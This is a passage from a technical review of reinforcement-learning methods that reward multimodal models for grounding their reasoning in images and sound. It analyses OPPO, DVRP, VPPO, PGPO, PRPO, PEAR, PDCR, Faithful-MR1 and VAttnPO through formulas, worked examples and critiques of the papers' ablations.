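*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for increasing this divergence. Its method, OPPO, trains a model to judge people's emotions from video, sound and text. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

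Let $T$ be the model's statements about the video $V$, and let $X$ be the rest of the input. Let $P(T\mid X)$ be the average of the model's predictions over all the videos that could accompany $X$. Then

$$D=I(T;V\mid X)+\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(T\mid X)\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}(T\mid X)\big]$$

$D$ is the average divergence between the full and masked predictions, and $I$ is the mutual information between the statements and the video. The last term can't be negative and measures how far the masked prediction is from a sensible average.

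Training can increase $D$ by making the masked predictions worse. For example, a model is shown one of two equally likely videos, one of a frowning face and one of a neutral face. It predicts "frown" 90% of the time for the first and 10% for the second, so the mutual information is 0.37. If it predicts "frown" half the time when the video is hidden, $D$ is also 0.37. If it predicts "frown" 99% of the time when the video is hidden, $D$ rises to 1.98, even though its predictions with the video visible are unchanged.

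Han and colleagues reply that the same weights produce both predictions, so distorting one would degrade the other and training would avoid it. PAPO's collapse is a counterexample. Its full and masked predictions also share their weights, yet training increased the divergence between them until both became incoherent.

Measuring mutual information perfectly would not solve the accuracy problem either. Suppose the model says "frown" 10% of the time for the frowning face and 90% of the time for the neutral one. The model is now usually wrong, but the mutual information is still 0.37.

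Their second result is more modest and holds up better. If the video determines the true visual cues, the model's statements can't carry more information about those cues than about the video. The statements therefore have to depend on the video to describe it reliably, but this dependence doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

### Applying the divergence only to evidence

Han and colleagues also object that PAPO increases the divergence for every token, including words such as "therefore" whose predictions need not depend on the image. The model can satisfy the objective by shifting its predictions for all tokens. VPPO uses the same kind of measurement to choose which tokens get credit. OPPO instead chooses them by comparing the text with known evidence.

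GPT-5 first splits reference explanations into cues, such as a furrowed brow or a trembling voice. During training, a program splits the model's reasoning into clauses. It then finds the cue most similar to each clause using an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. If the similarity exceeds 0.5, the clause counts as a statement about the video or the sound. OPPO then hides 70% of the matching input and increases the divergence only for that clause's tokens.

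The same comparison rewards the model for mentioning the cues. Unlike PAPO, this reward ties the model's statements to known facts, but it needs annotations, which PAPO does not. Embeddings can also be an imprecise check, since "she frowns" and "she doesn't frown" may receive similar vectors.

Han and colleagues measured the effect with 300 annotated examples and 1,000 probe questions. For each probe, they hid the video or the sound and asked the model about the hidden part, for example whether the video showed a frown. They counted a yes as a hallucination.

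| Training | Emotion benchmarks | Cues mentioned | Correct with video hidden | Correct with sound hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 58.0% | 59.2% | 33.0% |
| With cue reward | 79.5 | 62.6% | 64.8% | 39.4% |
| With cue reward and PAPO | 79.3 | 58.3% | 62.0% | 34.6% |
| With cue reward and OPPO's divergence | 81.1 | 70.4% | 76.4% | 50.6% |

Adding PAPO to the cue reward made every score slightly worse, while adding OPPO, the targeted version, improved them all. A variant of PAPO that masked video and sound separately still scored lower than OPPO, so the choice of tokens seems to matter more than the mask. The comparison somewhat favours OPPO, because Han and colleagues report results for five weights of their own loss but only one result for each version of PAPO.

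The probe results also need a control. "No" is always the right answer, so a model that had just become more inclined to say no would improve too. Asking the same questions with the video and sound restored would reveal this bias. OPPO's model still described hidden sounds as present in about half of the probes.

### Adding a penalty for changes that shouldn't matter

PAPO rewards a model for changing its predictions when evidence disappears. A model should also keep its predictions stable when the evidence is still there and only the picture quality changes. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, train for both. Their method, DVRP, runs each response through the model with the original image, a masked copy and a copy with added noise:

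$$J=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda_1D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^{\mathrm{mask}}]-\lambda_2D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^{\mathrm{noise}}]-\lambda_3\big(\mathcal H[\pi^{\mathrm{noise}}]+\mathcal H[\pi^{\mathrm{mask}}]\big)$$

Suppose a model reads a side length as 8 with a probability of 0.8. Adding noise to the image lowers the probability to 0.7, and masking lowers it to 0.3. If we treat all other readings as one alternative, the original prediction's divergence is 0.03 from the noisy prediction and 0.53 from the masked one. DVRP rewards this combination of a small divergence under noise and a large one under masking. Gao and colleagues compute each divergence over the model's whole vocabulary, so they avoid PAPO's difficulty with the ratio.

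The consistency term rules out some erratic behaviour, such as reacting to a few altered pixels, but it can't detect a stable mistake. If the side is 3 units long but the model reads it as 8 with the same three probabilities, every term in DVRP that concerns the image has the same value as it would for a correct reading.

Gao and colleagues tested each part on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training separate models for mathematics and medical images:

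| Training | Six mathematics scores | Four medical scores | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
| With masked images only | 64.0 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| With noisy images only | 63.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| With both | 65.2 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 | 67.2 |

The noise term alone adds 1.6 points, compared with 2.7 for masking. The noise term doesn't reward dependence on the image, so some of the benefit of training on altered images must come from something other than rewarding that dependence. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested NoisyRollout, a method that samples some training responses from mildly distorted images. It raised the 3B model's average from 47.9 to 50.6, compared with 49.9 for PAPO, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.9.

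The comparison with PAPO is less reliable than the comparison between DVRP's own parts. Gao and colleagues say they reproduced every baseline in the same environment, but their mathematics scores for PAPO are within 0.1 of those Wang and colleagues published on all six tests, for both the 3B and 7B models. Separate training runs would rarely agree that closely, so the scores may come from the earlier paper.

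They also support the method with a blind test in which GRPO lost little accuracy without images and DAPO improved, by 3.5% on MathVista. Ye and colleagues found the opposite on Geometry3K, where removing the test images erased most of the models' gains. The difference could come from the benchmarks, since many MathVista questions are multiple-choice and a model can answer some of them without the image.

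The right amount of masking and noise depends on the images. Gao and colleagues hid 60% of each mathematics image and added strong noise, but for medical images they hid only 20% and kept the noise mild, to preserve small signs of disease. If noise erases a lesion, the model should change its answer, but the consistency term would penalise the change. Before training, a developer can check whether the noise removes necessary details by having a person or a strong model answer a sample of questions from the noisy copies alone.

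## Giving more credit to the tokens that depend on the image

PAPO increases the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image for every token. VPPO (visually-perceptive policy optimization), by Huang and colleagues, instead uses a similar measurement to choose which tokens to train with the answer reward. These scores stay fixed during each update, so the model can't improve its objective just by increasing the divergence.

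### How VPPO selects tokens

The model samples eight responses to a question, then recomputes its predictions for them with a masked image, as in PAPO. The mask hides each patch with a probability of 0.5, compared with PAPO's 0.6. The dependence of token $t$ is

$$S_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid I,q,o_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid I_{\mathrm{mask}},q,o_{<t})\big]$$

VPPO updates only the 40% of tokens in each response with the highest scores. It also averages the scores over the whole response and uses that mean, $\bar S_i$, to scale the rollout's advantage:

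$$\hat A'_i=\alpha_i\hat A_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\frac{\bar S_i-\bar S_{\min}}{\bar S_{\max}-\bar S_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar S_{\min}$ and $\bar S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest means in the batch. Huang and colleagues set $\beta_{\min}$ to 0.9 and let $\beta_{\max}$ vary from batch to batch.

Suppose a rollout with the right answer to the circle problem consists of one sentence, "Since OA = OB, triangle AOB is isosceles." It has ten tokens, with these invented scores:

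| Token | Dependence | GRPO advantage | VPPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since | 0.04 | +1.22 | 0 |
| OA | 0.42 | +1.22 | +1.29 |
| = | 0.21 | +1.22 | +1.29 |
| OB | 0.12 | +1.22 | +1.29 |
| , | 0.00 | +1.22 | 0 |
| triangle | 0.05 | +1.22 | 0 |
| AOB | 0.09 | +1.22 | +1.29 |
| is | 0.01 | +1.22 | 0 |
| isosceles | 0.05 | +1.22 | 0 |
| . | 0.01 | +1.22 | 0 |

The mean dependence is 0.10. If the means in the batch range from 0.02 to 0.12 and $\beta_{\max}$ is 1.1, the factor is 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.06, which raises the advantage from 1.22 to 1.29. The word "isosceles" gets no credit, although the solution needs it. The model has already written "OA = OB" and can infer the word from that, so masking the image hardly changes the prediction.

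Wrong answers are a bigger problem, because the penalty can fall on tokens that read the image correctly. Suppose the sentence comes from rollout 3, which reads the diagram correctly and then makes an arithmetic error. Its advantage changes from −0.82 to −0.87, and in this sentence the whole penalty falls on the four tokens that read the diagram. If the arithmetic error isn't among the most image-dependent 40% of the response, it receives no penalty. Right answers to the same question can offset this by reinforcing the same reading, but the model gives few right answers to hard questions.

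### What the ablations show

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K and tested each part of the method against DAPO:

| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 55.0 |
| Random 40% of tokens | 54.8 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| 40% with the highest dependence | 57.1 |
| All tokens, with the rollout factor | 56.3 |
| Full VPPO | 57.5 |
| VPPO, with the factor applied to the reward | 56.8 |
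| VPPO, with graded weights instead of a cut-off | 56.2 |

The untrained model averaged 38.3, so ordinary DAPO accounts for 16.7 of the 19.2 points VPPO gained. Discarding a random 60% of tokens barely lowered DAPO's average. That run beat DAPO on six of the eight benchmarks, and its average was lower only because it scored 5.3 points lower on MMK12. The random run is the right control for the filter because it updates the same number of tokens. Choosing tokens by dependence instead of at random adds 2.3 points.

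The rollout factor matters less once the filter is in place. Compared with the filter alone, applying the factor to the advantage, as VPPO does, raises the score by 0.4 points, and applying it to the reward lowers the score by 0.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that scaling the reward makes the learning signal noisier. Scaling the reward also leaves wrong answers at zero, so only right answers receive the factor directly. The scores average eight attempts at each question, which reduces noise in the test results but not variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths may come from that variation.

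VPPO's gain was smaller on a 32B model, where it scored 64.6, compared with 63.5 for DAPO. Adding VPPO to plain GRPO on the 7B model raised the average from 53.1 to 54.8.

Huang and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by how far their probability fell when the image was masked, instead of by KL divergence. The average dropped to 50.3, well below the random control. They explain that the probability drop considers only the token the model wrote, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. But their code estimates the divergence with a function called "low_var_kl". *PEAR* (2026), which describes one of VPPO's successors, uses that name for the standard estimator discussed under PAPO, $r-\ln r-1$, which also uses only the written token. Here $r$ is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it.

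If VPPO's function is the same, it too depends only on the written token, and the explanation fails. The difference between the two measures is then how they treat small probabilities. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 loses 0.4 but scores only 0.14 on the estimator, while one that falls from 0.02 to 0.001 loses only 0.019 but scores 2.05. As in PAPO, tokens that the image makes less likely also get a positive score, so VPPO may favour surprising words as well as visual ones.

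### What the variance theorem leaves out

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for VPPO's success. Sampling makes each update noisy, and they derive an approximate relation between the variance of VPPO's update and GRPO's:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\mathrm{VPPO}})\approx k\,\mathbb E[\alpha^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{\mathrm{GRPO}})$$

With $k$ (the share of tokens kept) at 0.4 and $\alpha$ near 1, the variance falls by about 60%. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and similar in size, so keeping 40% of the terms leaves 40% of the variance. It does not depend on which tokens VPPO keeps, so it gives nearly the same reduction for keeping a random 40%, which did no better than DAPO.

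Lower variance helps only if the update keeps enough of its signal. A random 40% of tokens keeps 40% of the expected update, while the noise, measured as a standard deviation, falls only to √0.4, or 63%, of its original level. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by more than a third. To avoid lowering the ratio, the selected tokens have to carry at least 63% of the signal. The theorem doesn't establish whether they do, though the ablations suggest that image-dependent tokens carry more than a proportional share.

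Dropping tokens also biases the gradient. The standard policy gradient points, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward, provided it includes a term for every token that affects the reward. Suppose the model has read the diagram and must now choose between two theorems. This choice may determine the answer but depend little on the image. VPPO then leaves out the term that would make the better theorem more likely, and drawing more samples doesn't restore it. GRPO's clipping and normalisation also introduce bias, but they don't systematically exclude one kind of decision.

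The proof also assumes that a rollout's advantage is independent of its token gradients, and this undermines the argument more directly. Those gradients average to zero over the model's own samples, so if the advantage were independent of them, the expected update would be zero. The assumption may be tolerable for a rough estimate of noise, but it removes the relation between tokens and rewards that training relies on.

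### Redistributing credit with PGPO

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, replace VPPO's cut-off with graded weights. Their method, PGPO (perception-grounded policy optimization), compares predictions with the image and with no image at all. It takes $\ln(1+S_t)$ to tame extreme values, then rescales the results within each response so that they run from 0 to 1. The rescaled score $I_t$ determines a weight:

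$$\omega_t=\begin{cases}I_t/\tau & I_t<\tau\\[2pt] 1+\beta\,\dfrac{I_t-\tau}{1-\tau} & I_t\ge\tau\end{cases}\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i\,\omega_t\,\frac{|o_i|}{\sum_j\omega_j}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.4 and the boost $\beta$ is 2. The last fraction makes the weights average 1, so PGPO moves credit between tokens without changing the response's total. In the ten-token example, "OA" gets 4.28 times the normal advantage, "isosceles" gets half and the comma gets nothing.

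On eight scores, PGPO averaged 54.7 with the 7B model, against 54.1 for VPPO and 52.7 for DAPO. With the 3B model, the averages were 46.0, 45.3 and 43.8. Runs on the 3B model also separated the parts:

| Training | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 58.8 | 27.2 |
| Only boosting dependent tokens | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Only suppressing the others | 60.3 | 28.7 |
| Both, without preserving the total | 60.2 | 28.1 |
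| Full PGPO | 62.1 | 29.3 |

Suppressing tokens that don't depend on the image helped more than boosting those that do. But the gains depend on the settings. With the threshold at 0.6 and the same boost, the MathVerse score fell to 56.1, below DAPO's.

These results seem to conflict with VPPO's, where graded weights did worse than a cut-off, but the two papers graded the tokens differently. In the example, Huang and colleagues' formula gives "OA", the most visual token, a weight of 0.90 and the comma 0.23, so the comma still gets about a quarter as much weight. PGPO makes the gap between such tokens much larger. It scores only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than VPPO, which doesn't settle whether grading is better than a cut-off.

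The PGPO paper also tests whether dependence is related to accuracy. In captions of photographs, words for objects that were present had a higher average dependence than words for invented ones. This supports using dependence as a rough guide, because models often invent objects from habits of language. But rewarding dependence doesn't protect against misreading the image. PGPO also multiplies negative advantages, so if "OA = OB" appears in a wrong response, the penalty on "OA" grows from −0.82 to about −3.5.

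### Discounting tokens that react to noise

A prediction may change under a mask because the model has lost evidence, or because it reacts to almost any change in the pixels. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, try to tell these cases apart. They run each response with a heavily masked image, which gives the dependence $S_t$, and again with noise too faint for a person to notice, which gives a second divergence, $S'_t$. PRPO (perception-reinforced policy optimization) combines them as

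$$\mathrm{RVD}_t=S_t\cdot\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{S'_t}{S_t+\eta}\right)$$

where RVD stands for robust visual dependency. When the constant $\eta$ is negligible, this is simply $S_t-S'_t$, or zero if the noise has the larger effect. If "OA" scores 0.42 under the mask and 0.06 under noise, it keeps 0.36. If "=" scores 0.21 under both, it keeps nothing.

Word type can't replace this test, because Li and colleagues found that numbers, point names and geometric terms dominated both the stable and the unstable groups. DVRP, from Gao and colleagues, also uses noisy images, but it trains the model to be stable, whereas PRPO only changes how much credit unstable tokens get.

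An S-shaped curve turns the score into a weight on the advantage:

$$w_t=m+\frac{M-m}{1+\exp(-k(\mathrm{RVD}_t-\mu))}$$

With the 7B model, PRPO averaged 62.5 on seven benchmarks plus a vision-centred subset of MathVerse, and 61.2 without the noise test. VPPO averaged 60.8, but its scores match those in PGPO's paper, after rounding, on all six measures the papers share, so they probably don't come from a new run. The DAPO run in PRPO's paper is a poor baseline because it averaged 50.6, below GRPO's 56.9. Huang and colleagues' DAPO run similarly collapsed without an entropy penalty, averaging 49.0, compared with 55.0 with the penalty.

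The curve also varies credit much less than the fortyfold range its limits allow. Li and colleagues set the upper limit $M$ to 4, the lower limit $m$ to 0.1 and the steepness $k$ to 2, and they put the midpoint $\mu$ at the 25th percentile of the scores. Most tokens have a dependence below 0.1, so $\mu$ should be below 0.1 too. Because RVD can't be negative, the printed formula then gives every token a weight of at least 1.86, even one with no dependence on the image. The most visual token therefore gets at most 2.2 times as much credit as the least visual one.

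That makes another of the paper's results hard to explain. Moving $\mu$ from the 25th to the 40th percentile lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 61.9 to 47.2. Under the printed formula, that change would barely affect any weight. Either the code rescales the scores first or the second run failed for another reason. Anyone reimplementing PRPO should plot the weights before training.

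### Adding credit for uncertain words

VPPO, PGPO and PRPO give less credit to words such as "since" and "therefore" when they depend little on the image. These words often mark the points where a solution could take a different direction. PEAR adds credit for them when the model was unsure what to write.

It takes two scores for each token and rescales both to run from 0 to 1 within the response. The first, $\hat v_t$, is visual dependence, estimated with the formula given earlier. The second, $\hat h_t$, comes from $-\ln\pi(o_t)$, which is high when the model wrote a token it considered unlikely. Strictly, this is the surprise of one token, and its average over possible tokens is the entropy. PEAR then computes

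$$e_t=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{\hat h_t-0.5}{0.5}\right)^2 & \hat h_t\ge0.5\\[4pt]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_t=\hat v_t+(1-\hat v_t)\,e_t$$

and gives each token a weight proportional to $1+1.2\,c_t$, scaled so that the weights average 1. The factor $1-\hat v_t$ directs most of the extra credit to tokens with low visual dependence.

The table applies PEAR to the ten-token example, with invented surprise scores, and compares its weights with those of the earlier methods:

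| Token | Surprise | VPPO | PGPO | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since | 2.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| OA | 0.5 | 1.06 | 4.28 | 1.53 |
| = | 0.3 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| OB | 0.0 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| , | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| triangle | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| AOB | 0.0 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| is | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| isosceles | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| . | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

PEAR is the mildest of the three because no token can get more than 2.2 times the credit of another. It treats "Since" like "OA", and every token, including "isosceles", keeps some credit.

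On eight scores, PEAR averaged 52.7 with the 7B model, against 50.6 for GRPO and 51.6 for PAPO. It also raised the average on four text-only benchmarks from GRPO's 45.1 to 46.2, which fits a method that gives credit to reasoning words. The 3B ablation is more surprising:

| Training, 3B model | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.3 |
| DAPO | 44.4 |
| PEAR, visual dependence only | 42.5 |
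| PEAR, entropy gain only | 44.9 |
| Full PEAR | 46.3 |

Here entropy beats visual dependence by 2.4 points, and weighting by visual dependence alone does worse than DAPO. In Huang and colleagues' runs, visual dependence beat entropy by 1.4 points when each selected 40% of tokens. The experiments differ in model size, in the measure of uncertainty and in whether the other tokens kept any credit. PEAR's paper acknowledges that it didn't repeat every setting with different random seeds. Its results also suggest that runs can vary a lot, since lowering the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced the score by 4.9 points, more than the gap between the two signals.

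The papers also disagree about which words depend on the image. Huang and colleagues highlight "Since" and "Therefore" among the most image-dependent tokens in a geometry solution, while *PEAR* gives an example in which the same words depend only weakly on the image. Both can be right, because VPPO always keeps 40% of a response's tokens. Only a small minority of tokens depend strongly on the image, so the selection has to include many with modest scores.

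### Scoring visual and textual steps separately

*PDCR* works with sentences instead of tokens and adds a reward for progress. PDCR (perception-decomposed confidence reward) splits a response into steps at line breaks and sentence ends. It then measures how much each step $h_k$ raises the model's confidence in the correct answer $Y$:

$$g_k=\ln\pi(Y\mid I,q,h_{\le k})-\ln\pi(Y\mid I,q,h_{<k})$$

A step that raises the probability of "25°" from 0.20 to 0.25 gains 0.22, and one that raises it from 0.25 to 0.90 gains 1.28. To find the visual steps, PDCR compares how probable each step is with the real image and with a white one:

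$$V_k=\ln\pi(h_k\mid I,q,h_{<k})-\ln\pi(h_k\mid I_{\mathrm{white}},q,h_{<k})$$

PDCR separates the visual steps in each response from the textual ones using Otsu's method, a standard way to split values into two groups. For each step, it adds up the gains from that step onwards, discounting later ones, and rescales the totals separately for visual and textual steps. A step's advantage is the sum of this rescaled total, weighted by 0.3, and the ordinary answer advantage, weighted by 0.7.

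Separate scaling matters when one group's totals vary much more than the other's. Suppose the totals in a batch range from −0.2 to 0.2 for visual steps and from −2 to 2 for textual steps. On a shared scale from 0 to 1, the worst visual step scores 0.45 and the best 0.55, so training hardly distinguishes them. On their own scale, they score 0 and 1. But separate scaling also magnifies noise if the visual steps differ only by chance.

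With Qwen3-VL-8B, PDCR averaged 59.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for GRPO. The same confidence reward without the split averaged 58.5, so the split added 0.6 points. However, PDCR scored slightly below GRPO on one benchmark of real-world photographs.

The split agreed with GPT-5's labels for about 76% of steps. Replacing the white image with a blurred or noisy one made no difference, but rotating the image lowered agreement to 66%, presumably because the model could still read the rotated image. Because $g_k$ measures confidence in the answer, even a perfect split wouldn't make the reward a test of perception. A false statement about the diagram earns credit if it makes the right answer more likely.

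### Whether attention shows what the model used

All these methods compare predictions with and without the image. Another option is to record where the model attends as it writes each word, but attention may not show what caused an output. A patch can receive a high weight and still contribute little, because its vector may hold nothing relevant or later layers may discard it. A word can also depend on a patch it doesn't attend to, if an earlier word already carries that patch's information. In the example, "isosceles" may draw on "OA = OB" and not on the diagram.

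The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence for using attention. Biasing an untrained model's attention towards the image made it more accurate in FrozenLake, but directly rewarding attention to the image barely helped in the VAPO experiments. More attention to the image doesn't help if the model attends to the wrong part of it or at the wrong time.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) deals with the timing by testing where in a response the image matters. Its training starts with supervised examples in which a special token comes before the reasoning. A loss on that token encourages it to place 80% of its attention on boxes around the relevant parts of the image. During reinforcement learning, a program masks those boxes and measures how much each token's prediction shifts. It then compares the average attention to the image from the tokens that shift strongly, $a_{\mathrm{dep}}$, with the average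 from all the others, $a_{\mathrm{other}}$:

$$g=\frac{a_{\mathrm{dep}}}{a_{\mathrm{other}}+\epsilon},\qquad r_{\mathrm{attn}}=\begin{cases}1 & g>2\text{ and the answer is right}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method computes separate GRPO advantages for the answer and for attention, then adds the second with a weight of 0.3 for the 7B model. These are its results on seven benchmarks:

| Training, 7B model | Average |
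|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.9 |
| VPPO | 49.5 |
| Supervised examples, then GRPO | 48.6 |
| Supervised examples with the attention loss, then GRPO | 49.2 |
| Full Faithful-MR1 | 51.3 |

The attention reward adds 2.1 points, a fairer measure of its value than the 3.4-point lead over GRPO.

The masking makes the choice of tokens less arbitrary, but it answers only part of the objection. It shows that a prediction depends on the boxed region. The reward, however, counts attention to any part of the image, so a token can count toward it while attending to the wrong region. The model can also raise $g$ by attending less to the image at other tokens. If $a_{\mathrm{dep}}$ stays at 0.20 and $a_{\mathrm{other}}$ falls from 0.12 to 0.09, $g$ rises from 1.7 to 2.2 and the response earns the reward.

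*Faithful-MR1*'s analysis of the reasoning has a similar ambiguity. Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts needed for 788 MathVerse problems and checked which ones each response stated correctly and then used. The last column multiplies the first two:

| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts that the solution used | Facts stated and used | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
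| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41.3% | 26.5% |
| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 45.1% |

The untrained model, VPPO and Faithful-MR1 state and use almost the same share of the facts needed for a solution. Faithful-MR1 has the highest rate of use among stated facts because it states fewer that it then ignores. The paper links final accuracy to this rate, but the untrained model has a high rate and by far the lowest accuracy.

 

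Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, focus on where the model looks. They treat attention as a proxy that needs testing, not as proof of what caused an answer. During training, the model that sampled the responses also reads the question followed by the correct answer. A program records how the answer's tokens spread their attention over the image patches at one layer, which gives a reference distribution $P$. It then compares $P$ with the distribution $Q_t$ for each token of a rollout:

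$$s_t=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(Q_t\,\|\,P)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2, so $s_t$ runs from 0 to 1. VAttnPO subtracts the response's average similarity, which leaves positive credit for tokens that match the reference better than average and negative credit for the rest. It gives later tokens more weight, then shrinks the larger side until the credits $d_t$ sum to zero. Credits of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, for example, become +0.15, +0.05 and −0.2. The final advantage is

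$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i+\alpha d_t$$

Adding the credit to the advantage avoids VPPO's problem with wrong answers. If $\alpha d_t$ is +0.2 for a token that depends on the right part of the image, the token's advantage rises from +1.22 to +1.42 in a right response and from −0.82 to −0.62 in a wrong one. VPPO and PGPO would increase the penalty for this token in the wrong response.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, VAttnPO raised the average on six image benchmarks from GRPO's 70.97 to 73.50. Several controls tested whether the attention pattern was responsible:

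| Training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.97 |
| Reference from a wrong answer | 68.92 |
| Reference with its patches shuffled | 70.46 |
| Credits shuffled among tokens | 70.86 |
| No position weighting | 72.35 |
| Position weighting without balancing | 70.84 |
| Full VAttnPO | 73.50 |

The gain disappears when the reference points to the wrong patches or the credit goes to the wrong tokens, which is good evidence that the pattern contains useful information. However, the balancing step alone accounts for 2.7 points, more than VAttnPO's lead over GRPO. Because the result depends so heavily on one adjustment, it needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. The gains were also smaller on other models, at 0.91 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.56 for InternVL3-8B.

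Zheng and colleagues also tested the causal question on 200 examples. They picked out the words that attended most to the reference region and hid them from the rest of the response. The model's probability for its original answer fell more than when they hid low-attention words, random words or words at similar positions. The words therefore matter to the answer, but they might matter because they contain a key number, regardless of what the model was attending to when it wrote them. Keeping the words but blocking only their attention to the image region would test directly whether that attention affects the answer.

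## Setting the strength, timing and cost of the signal

Most perception signals have a weight that sets their strength, and some weights need much more careful tuning than others. Perception-R1 performed about equally well with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, while PAPO's 3B model collapsed when its weight doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the difference comes from GRPO's normalisation, which rescales rewards like Perception-R1's but not loss terms like PAPO's.

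### Why a reward's weight can cancel out

Suppose all five rollouts for a question are correct and well formatted, and a judge gives them perception scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If the perception reward has weight $\gamma$, the first rollout's reward is $0.2\gamma$ above the group's mean, the last is $0.2\gamma$ below it, and the other three equal it. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\gamma\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2+0.2^2}{5}}\approx0.126\,\gamma$$

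The first rollout's advantage is therefore $0.2\gamma/0.126\gamma$, or +1.58. The last gets −1.58 and the others get 0. Since $\gamma$ cancels, a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 10. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$, which matters only for extremely small weights.) $\gamma$ also cancels when all five answers are wrong.

The size of the gaps between scores cancels too. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 also give +1.58, 0, 0, 0 and −1.58, so a trivial difference between responses can produce a full-sized update. If all five correct rollouts state all four facts on a Perception-R1 list, but the judge overlooks one fact in one rollout, the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. The advantages are then +0.5 for four rollouts and −2.0 for the fifth. The fifth rollout is penalized heavily for the judge's mistake, and lowering the weight wouldn't reduce the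 penalty.

The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The next table keeps the original perception scores but makes the first rollout's answer wrong. Accuracy has a weight of 0.9, as in Perception-R1.

| Rollout | Perception score | Advantage, weight 0.1 | Advantage, weight 0.7 | Advantage, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.8 | −2.00 | −1.97 | −0.50 |
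| Three right answers | 0.6 each | +0.51 | +0.61 | +0.75 |
| Right answer | 0.4 | +0.46 | +0.14 | −1.75 |

At 0.7, the right answer with poor perception gets much less credit than the other right answers. Above 2.25, it ranks below the wrong answer.

Xiao and colleagues tried perception weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for Perception-R1, and the averages over eight benchmarks were 52.6, 52.9, 52.7, 53.0 and 52.5 respectively. They attribute the flat results to GRPO's normalisation, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Training probably made the effect stronger, because the model went through the same 1,442 problems 25 times, and groups with five right answers should have become common. The range of weights also helps explain the result, because with accuracy weighted at 0.9, a perception weight below 0.9 cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one in the same format.

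The runs don't show which of the five weights is best. All five raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.3 points over the run with only the repetition penalty. MathVista scores varied much more, from 72.4 to 75.5, with no clear trend.

Noise lowered some scores more than the averages show. When Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the judge's marks, the score on MathVista fell from 74.2 to 70.0 and on MathVerse from 54.3 to 50.6. Both scores are below plain GRPO's, although these benchmarks contain many geometry problems like those in training. The score on MMMU, which covers other subjects, stayed at 60.9.

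### Making the weight count

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a version of GRPO for several rewards, shows the effect with groups of two rollouts. GRPO gives rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1.0 for the second. In the group with five right answers, the first and last rollouts would get advantages of ±0.02 at a weight of 0.1 and ±0.14 at 0.7.

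GDPO itself keeps the division but normalises each reward separately before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning sheet music into code, writes the calculation as

$$A_k^{(i)}=\frac{r_k^{(i)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\varepsilon},\qquad A_{\text{sum}}^{(i)}=\sum_k w_kA_k^{(i)}$$

where $r_k^{(i)}$ is the $k$-th reward of rollout $i$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch. With five right answers, the accuracy part is zero and the perception part is ±1.58 times its weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives ±0.16 before the final step. The weight now limits how much damage a judging error can do.

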